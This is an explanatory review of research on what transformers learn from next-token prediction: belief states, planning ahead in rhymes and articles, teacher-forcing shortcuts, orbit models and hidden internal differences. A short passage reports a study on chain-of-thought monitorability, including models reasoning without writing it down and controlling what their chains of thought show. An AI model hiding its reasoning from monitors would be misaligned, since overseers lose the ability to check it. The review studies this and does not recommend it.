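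A network could also reach good beliefs by memorising one for each input it has seen. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested for this with 45 transformers of about 4,000 weights each. The training data came in groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the cause's value. Two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that conflict cancel out. The models trained on three sets of symbols, but for one set they never had to infer the cause from both effects. They still made that inference far better than a random baseline, although with about ten times their overall error. When the researchers edited the models' internal representation of the evidence about the cause, the predictions changed roughly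 as Bayes' rule requires.

### Several hidden processes at once

A joint belief about several hidden processes can need many dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses five independent processes running side by side, each with three possible hidden states. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions because the probabilities sum to one. But if the processes stay independent given the tokens, every joint probability is a product of five separate ones. A factored representation, which keeps a separate two-dimensional belief about each process, then holds the same information in 10 dimensions.

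The researchers merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token revealed its five parts. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint representation would have needed 135. The parts of the activations for the five processes were also nearly at right angles to one another. Wider models gave similar results, even though they had ample room for all 242 dimensions.

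In that experiment, a model can keep separate beliefs about the five processes without losing accuracy. A noisy version of the experiment replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Each token then carries information about all five processes or about none of them, and an observer can't tell which, so the correct beliefs about the five become linked. Separate beliefs leave out these links and so give less accurate predictions. Even so, at every noise level the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they slowly spread into further dimensions. The loss favours the more accurate joint beliefs, so the early use of separate ones suggests an inductive bias.

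These experiments show how transformers arrange beliefs, but not whether they keep more information than is needed to predict the next token. This is because in each of the five processes, as in Mess3, the belief and the next-output probabilities determine each other.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to agents that influence each other. Each agent is a simple random program that takes the other's output as its input. The paper proves that if the agents start out uncorrelated and every action appears in the sequence, the correct beliefs about them stay separable despite the influence. A transformer trained on such a pair represented the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

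The researchers then replaced the model's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief, so the network uses these representations, although the intervention didn't work for every process they tried. Separate beliefs about each agent also take fewer dimensions than one joint belief, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In a ring of five agents that pass messages along, a joint belief has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions and separate beliefs have 8 × 5 = 40. The trained networks used close to the number of dimensions that separate beliefs require.

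In the process built to test this, hiding one agent's actions from the sequence entangled the two agents' hidden states, which raised the correct belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. The average number of dimensions the trained networks used rose from 16 to 27. Ordinary writing leaves out most of what the people in it see and do, so the hidden processes behind it may be harder to separate than those in the experiments.

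### Why the loss does not guarantee a belief state

A perfect next-token predictor doesn't have to form a belief state in the vector that feeds its output matrix. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with a model that perfectly predicts a language with only two, equally likely texts, ACA and BCB.

| Text so far | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, 50% each |
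| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The model's loss is log 2 on the first token, which is the minimum possible, and zero on every later token. Its final vector is the same after A as after B, so this vector doesn't reveal how the text will end. This doesn't increase the loss, because the model can use attention at the next position to retrieve the first letter.

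A recurrent network, an older design, carries only a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that in an optimal recurrent network, this summary must hold all the information the past provides about the future. For transformers, they propose the looser hypothesis that this information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

A longer example, with the texts ACCA and BCCB, shows that the loss doesn't guarantee this either. At the second position the model only has to predict another C, so every layer there can ignore the first letter. At the third position, attention can retrieve the first letter directly. The prediction is still perfect, even though no layer at the second position represents the belief.

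Predicting several tokens ahead doesn't guarantee a belief state either. Hu and colleagues use the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D is followed by two matching letters and S by two different ones. After D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model that forecasts each position separately can therefore give the same correct probabilities after D and S, and its vector need not record whether the last two letters will match.

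Hu and colleagues change the training task to close this gap. Their model receives the beginning and the end of a text, and predicts both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If both predictions are perfect, the vector for the beginning is enough to generate the rest of the text backwards, starting with its last token, so the vector must be a belief state. The change helped with planning problems but hardly affected next-token loss. On a set of short stories, an improved version reached a loss of 0.926, compared with 0.929 for a standard model.

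In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research present a method that needs less compute. They train a small extra network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next final vector from its current one and the next token. In the ACA language, if the transformer had the same vector after A and B, the extra network would receive identical inputs in both cases, since C comes next either way. It can't predict two different vectors from the same inputs, so its loss stays above zero unless the transformer's first vector records the first letter.

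The general proof works the same way. The current vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token the small network gives the next vector. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of every possible continuation, so the current vector must contain everything the past tokens reveal about future ones. Teoh and colleagues report gains over ordinary training on tests of reasoning, planning and language modelling. After training, the transformer can run without the small network.

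### What networks do when either solution works

The theorem shows that some perfect predictors lack a compact belief state, but training may rarely produce them. In the RRXOR experiment, the information was spread across the layers and missing from the final one, which is compatible with the theorem. Hu and colleagues describe this as a non-compact belief state.

Other trained transformers seem to use a simpler method. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. The network computed each prediction afresh from recent tokens and showed no sign of carrying forward and updating a belief about the hidden state.

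This shortcut works when the influence of a process's past fades quickly. If the swapped coins change often enough, for instance, tosses from long ago hardly matter. *Filter stability* means that two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same tokens come to agree. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) uses this property to work out how many recent tokens are needed for near-optimal prediction.

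When recent tokens nearly determine the belief, regression can recover the belief even from the activations of a network that tracks only those tokens. A high R² therefore shows that the activations contain information about the belief, but showing that the network updates a belief step by step requires other evidence.

Next-token prediction selects for whatever information improves each prediction when the model makes it. It doesn't select for a single vector that summarises the whole past, since a model that re-reads the text can predict equally well. But a finite network may do better by storing a partial result than by recomputing it at every position, so belief states can lower the loss in practice. Inductive bias explains their linear and separate forms better than selection by the loss does.

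### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can describe any collection of text. The theory therefore covers natural language in principle, but this description doesn't identify the states. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, a full belief about the states would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could represent it only in compressed form. One way to compress it is to keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the hidden process.

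Large language models represent beliefs about artificial sequences that they first see in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-token strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Most of these processes were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear regression on the best layer recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

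For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-token probabilities could explain. When the researchers replaced the encoded beliefs at the last ten positions, the model's predictions changed to match the new beliefs, and in some cases were as accurate as those of the unedited model. But the researchers could not establish whether the information beyond the next token affects later predictions.

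The models' outputs were also less accurate than the high R² might suggest. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. Strings with no long-range structure also gave a high R² for most families, so part of the score reflects more general features of the activations. Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models on 75 processes and found that no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions throughout. They also found that early layers contained relevant information that later layers bypassed.

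*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea added one of eight fixed vectors to its residual stream at each token. The choice of vector was the hidden state, which stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on this text alone.

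Regression recovered the correct belief from the new model with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that also had the writing model's probabilities. A control model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the current state by its effect on the words, and only about 0.08 from learning which states follow which. As expected, the new model's advantage over the control disappeared before the first change of state, where knowing the ring can't help.

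Evidence from natural text is even more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs over a few states would, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, at least for some inputs. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

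Only one of the five also gave a promising result when Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, and the generated text matched the intended corner 42% of the time. But one of the random groups reached 36%, and the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text. With ordinary writing, researchers also lack a set of correct beliefs to compare with the model's.

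## Computing ahead of the next word

Language models end couplets on a rhyme and write "an" before "accountant", which suggests that they prepare for later words even though cross-entropy scores one token at a time. Belief states are one form of preparation. A model could also compute part of a later answer in advance, or choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it.

### How a later loss trains an earlier computation

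The loss for a text is a sum, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, with one term for the prediction at each position. Imagine that the network had separate weights θᵢ at each position i. The weights at position 3 affect ℓ₃ directly. They also affect the vectors that attention reads at positions 4, 5 and beyond, and so they affect those losses too. The gradient for the weights at position i is therefore

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

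A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its gradient adds up these sums over all positions. With 64 positions, 64 of the terms reflect how a computation affects the loss at its own position, and 2,016 reflect how it affects the loss at a later position, though many of those 2,016 may be tiny.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why activations at one position help with later predictions. Under the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the model computes some features because they will help later, even though they are useless for the current prediction. For example, in "The sum of 36 and 59 is", working out 95 as soon as "59" arrives would be pre-caching, since the next word is "is" whatever the sum. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones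 that later predictions need. For instance, recognising that a text is in French helps the model predict the next word, and later positions can use the same information.

### Training with the backward flow cut

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models. Their attention still reads earlier positions, but the optimiser treats what it reads as fixed, so later losses send no gradient to earlier computations. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs but has no training signal for pre-caching. The difference between its loss and an ordinary model's estimates how much pre-caching helps. The researchers prove that this procedure finds a truly myopic solution under conditions that include a strongly convex loss. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so for them the method is an approximation.

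The first experiment used a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number x and usually has to output x. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine when its number arrives and add up ten of them later. Computing all ten sines only when the sum is needed puts far more work on a single layer.

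| p | Error, myopic training | Error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The errors are divided by p to make the rows comparable, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. At p = 0.01, a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model computed the sines anyway. Linear regression could recover sin(10x) from the first layer's activations at the number's own position. Since x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated, the regression could not have produced the sine from x alone.

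The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions reached 5.33. Reading the context therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 nats, or 94% as much, with myopic training. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary model at the start of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer.

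Computing for later tokens also worsened the ordinary model's current predictions only slightly. Wu and colleagues trained another model that used the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but was optimised only for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The researchers trained these models further after ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap could come from disrupting computations the models had already learned. All the training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead preparation could be useful.

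### When a later word helps predict the next one

Even without the backward flow, training favors looking ahead. People choose words with later words in mind, so a good guess about a later word helps to predict the next one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. Suppose one model gives "an" a probability of 15% without predicting the noun, while another predicts "accountant" and gives "an" 90%. When "an" comes next, the first model's loss is 1.90 nats and the second's is 0.11, so the loss on the article alone selects for predicting the noun.

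Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word caused it to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that fit it (*backward planning*). Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where the following word required it, in over 80% of such cases. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

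The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a feed-forward layer's computation as features. Few features are active at once, and ideally each stands for one concept. Before the 14-billion-parameter model produced "a" or "an", it had active features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

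A model might store "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it would not need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in sentences about how many dogs are left, where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a subtraction. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Choosing the right verb therefore required both computing the number and using it before writing it.

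### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhymes can require a model to prepare further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

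They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features associated with comparisons. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions across most of a line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

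Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines of couplets with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line switched the rhyme of the second. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one did without the change.

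To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word it filled in belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the model filled in a word with that rhyme at similar rates. They conclude that planning is universal in these models and begins at 1 billion parameters or fewer.

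Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in some of the same Qwen3 models. Changing the features for the rhyming sound moved the larger models to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words in the middle of the line changed too, but they didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme. With the final word removed and the features still changed, the models reached the new rhyme as often from the original line as from the rewritten one.

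The two tests measure different things. The test by Maar and colleagues gives a positive result if any part of the line favours the rhyme, even a closing phrase such as "bathed in a golden" just before "light". Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the rewritten line added anything when the model was already being steered towards the rhyme, and strong steering could hide a small contribution from the words.

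Other results suggest that open models mostly prepare only a short way ahead. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four examples to two attention heads, which usually influenced predictions only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger Qwen3 models that led to whole phrases such as "in the night". Neither study shows small models routinely building a whole line around its last word.

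### Information that is present but unused

The effect of steering at the rhyming word also has a simpler explanation. If researchers alter the activations at "fright" to resemble those at "fear", a model that makes no plan will still attend back to the altered word when it reaches the end of the second line, and rhyme with it. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it has no sound of its own.

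In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations of 14 models. The models came from three families and had up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme word clearly better from activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. In general text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

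They then replaced the activations at one position, in every layer, with activations from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but changing it there had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Attention may have copied information from the rhyming word to a place where nothing later used it. In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controls the rhyme moved to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is very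 large.

Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in Gemma3 27B and the much smaller Gemma2 9B. So whether a model uses the line break doesn't depend on size alone. Neither study establishes what in the architecture or training accounts for it.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe can learn to do part of the task itself. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes before an answer revealed about the codes for later tokens. On tasks that required looking far ahead, the early activations contained information about distant tokens, but where local grammar was enough, the information was mostly about the next token. Training models to predict several future tokens at once reduced this concentration on the next token only modestly. Like a probe,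 this method shows what information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

### A shortcut that defeats planning

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, even if the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan, and they built a path-finding task to show how.

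The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the graph's connections in random order, along with the centre and a target at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the target. The only decision is which node to visit first after the centre, and getting it right requires tracing the arm back from the target.

With teacher forcing, every later node is easy to predict because the true previous node is already in the input, so the model only has to look up the one connection that continues from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

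Suppose there are five arms, each with ten nodes after the centre. A model that has learned only the look-up has a loss of log 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first node and zero on the other nine, so its average loss is 0.16 nats per token. But when it writes a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it reaches the target only 20% of the time.

The shortcut also makes the correct method harder to learn. Once the look-up predicts the later nodes, their losses provide almost no gradient. The model must then learn the whole procedure for tracing an arm from the loss on one token, with no credit for intermediate steps. The transformers that failed to learn parity in a single step faced a similar problem. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the shortcut as absorbing the supervision from every other token, and looks for ways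 to make that supervision useful.

To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true path in the input with copies of a meaningless token. This made the look-up impossible, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Some models then learned the task, which supports the claim that the shortcut caused the failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that removing the shortcut this way didn't work consistently. Transformers can in principle represent a solution to the task, so the failure comes from training, not from a lack of capacity.

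Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the problem extends to more complex planning tasks. The star graph is an extreme case because all the difficulty lies in a single decision, which the rest of the answer reveals. In the article and rhyme examples, a later word helps predict several kinds of earlier word across a huge number of texts, so the model has more chances to learn the connection.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may still weaken the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" for the next prediction, so the error raises the loss on only one token. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. But the tuned models also rhymed better in general, and the comparison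 doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of training on demonstrations.

### Reasoning that is not written down

Computing ahead can also let a model solve problems without showing its working. Some models do better when the prompt includes filler tokens, which add no information but give the network more positions at which to compute. In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found evidence that this benefit depends on pre-caching, as expected, because work done on a filler token is useful only to later predictions.

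OpenAI researchers have linked unwritten reasoning to pretraining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. One of their two measures was how well models reason without a chain of thought. This ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and with some changes to the architecture.

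Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so it falls from 7.4 to 6.7 when the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats. The result therefore links better next-token prediction to more capable unwritten reasoning, although the loss has no term for reasoning. The other measure was how much a model can control what its chain of thought shows, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-written text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

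Several mechanisms could explain the link with perplexity. A model with a lower loss might store more partial results at earlier positions, as the pre-caching hypothesis proposes. It might also do more computation within a single position, or recall answers that a weaker model would have to work out.

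## Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also solves problems that Kepler's geometry can't, such as finding the force on a planet. Both methods predict positions well, so a network with a low loss on positions may have learned either method or neither.

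In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Each sequence gave the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the model could learn by next-token prediction with the usual cross-entropy loss.

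On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if the model had repeated the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

### Probing a model by what it learns next

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines how the system evolves. Linear probes can't show whether the model relies on this state, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how it extrapolates from a few new examples. Many functions fit the same few examples, and the ones a model tends to learn reveal its inductive bias. They apply this term to the pretrained model as well as to its architecture and optimiser.

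Their inductive-bias probe starts with a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on it, record the copy's answers to other inputs, and repeat this with many such datasets. In the simplest version, each state gets a random label of 0 or 1. If the model groups inputs by state, every copy should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and many copies should give different answers to two inputs with different states. A model that always answers 1 would pass the first test and fail the second.

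For the orbits, the researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples, whose outputs were linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple predictor given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Five laws of gravity

The force between a planet and the sun is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / d²

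where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, d is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other positions were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three didn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of an oracle's predictions.

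The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A light planet's orbit shows how fast the planet accelerates but reveals almost nothing about its mass, and the force depends on both. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses. The formula derived from this model's predictions was F ∝ m₁/eᵈ, in which force correctly decreases with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

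Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model instead learns which next tokens are possible. A transformer trained on lists of moves predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time. In the probe, it was worse at telling different boards apart when they allowed the same next moves, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 for other pairs (1 is perfect). When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

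The loss at each position directly rewards the model for predicting the next move correctly, and the model can work out the rest of the board later from the move list. Still, transformers don't always discard information that is irrelevant to the next token. Those trained on hidden Markov models kept distinctions that mattered only for predicting later tokens. Pretraining on Othello also helped with new tasks. It raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%, although it didn't improve the probe's measure of whether the model treats identical boards alike.

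### A poor map of space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a problem in the original orbit model's input. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear prediction of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these predictions broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity, and these vectors don't provide them, at least not in linear form.

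In smaller experiments with sine waves, the error in the map followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With ten times as many bins, the network would therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Progress slowed at larger scales, and using fewer bins helped far more than using longer vectors.

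The cross-entropy loss adds to the difficulty because it depends only on the probability the model gives the correct bin. The loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on the neighbouring bin or on one at the far side of the solar system.

### Smooth coordinates, noisy contexts and a short window

Liu and colleagues made three changes, using a simpler dataset with one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

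| Change | What it alters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous coordinates | Loss and input format | The input already contains the map |
| Random noise on past positions | Training data | Small errors stop building up |
| A window of 2 positions instead of 100 | Architecture | Forces replace ellipses |

With continuous coordinates, the network outputs a position instead of probabilities for bins, and squared error replaces cross-entropy. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when a model continues from its own predictions, often sending the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training size they tried.

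Even after these two changes, the network didn't use Newton's method. With a window of 100 positions, linear regression recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). With a window of two positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

Any ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

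d = A − Bx − Cy

where x and y give the planet's position relative to the sun and A, B and C are constants. Three positions are enough to determine the three constants, so a network with a long window can fit the curve and continue along it. Two positions are too few for curve-fitting alone, but they are enough if the network computes the effect of gravity:

next ≈ 2 · current − previous − Δt² · current/d³

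The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. No mass appears because Liu and colleagues set the sun's gravity to 1 in every orbit. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with their time step of 0.2, a straight line misses the next position by 0.04. Including the last term reduces the miss to about 0.0001.

The longer window also gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. Extending a straight line from two noisy positions more than doubles the noise, while fitting a curve to 100 positions averages much of it out. So when both methods are available, fitting an ellipse gives a lower loss. The network used forces only when its architecture prevented it from fitting an ellipse.

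Liu and colleagues' result may not carry over directly to the original problem. In their setup, the sun's gravity never changes, so the planet's acceleration depends only on its position. In the original data, the sun's mass varies between systems, and two positions aren't enough to determine both the mass and the velocity. Also, their only evidence for forces comes from linear probes.

### The same outputs from different weights

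The networks with long and short windows differ in both accuracy and method, but two networks can also differ internally while giving identical outputs.

Suppose a small network must output whether a picture contains a cat and whether it contains a car. Its inputs are two numbers, *cat* and *car*, each 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat output | Car output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
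| Network A | cat | car | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
| Network B | cat + car | car | neuron 1 − neuron 2 | neuron 2 |

Both networks are always right, so the loss gives neither any reason to change into the other, although neuron 1 in network B responds to both cats and cars. (Preference training leaves a similar gap, since models with different motives can earn the same reward.)

The difference shows up when the networks learn something new. Suppose we add a third output to each, with weights that start at zero, and train only those weights to give 1 for a picture of a cat. In both networks, a cat activates only neuron 1, so training raises only the weight from neuron 1, until it reaches 1. In network B, a car also activates neuron 1, so the new output for a car is 1, while in network A it is 0. Networks that behave alike on their original task can therefore extrapolate differently from the same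 new examples, and Vafa and colleagues' probe relies on this.

### Trained networks that differ inside

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture.

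They then drew the activity of every hidden neuron as an image. The evolved network built the skull from regular, reusable parts, while the other network used a disorganised mixture. When they varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at altering one underlying feature of a picture without changing the rest.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. A fractured network might do addition one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems, so improving one wouldn't help the other.

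They only hypothesize that large models have the same problem. Each of their networks produces a single picture, and the networks differed in more than their training algorithm. Evolution built up the structure of its networks along with their weights, while gradient descent adjusted the weights of a fixed structure to match a finished picture. The result shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but not how often this happens in language models.

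*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* by Mutlu (2026) tests whether further training removes such differences. Mutlu trained pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

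In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached nearly equal accuracy within 10,000 updates. Their internal representations still differed, with an average score of 0.139 on a scale where zero means a perfect match. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, when the networks' accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points. The result was similar when both stages used all ten digits, upright in one stage and rotated in the other.

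The networks in each pair still disagreed on about 3% of images, so part of the internal difference may reflect a difference in behaviour. But their representations contained much the same information. New linear classifiers trained on 500 labelled examples of each digit worked almost equally well on either network's activations. Mutlu limits the conclusion to small networks and this training procedure.

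### Neurons that have one main job

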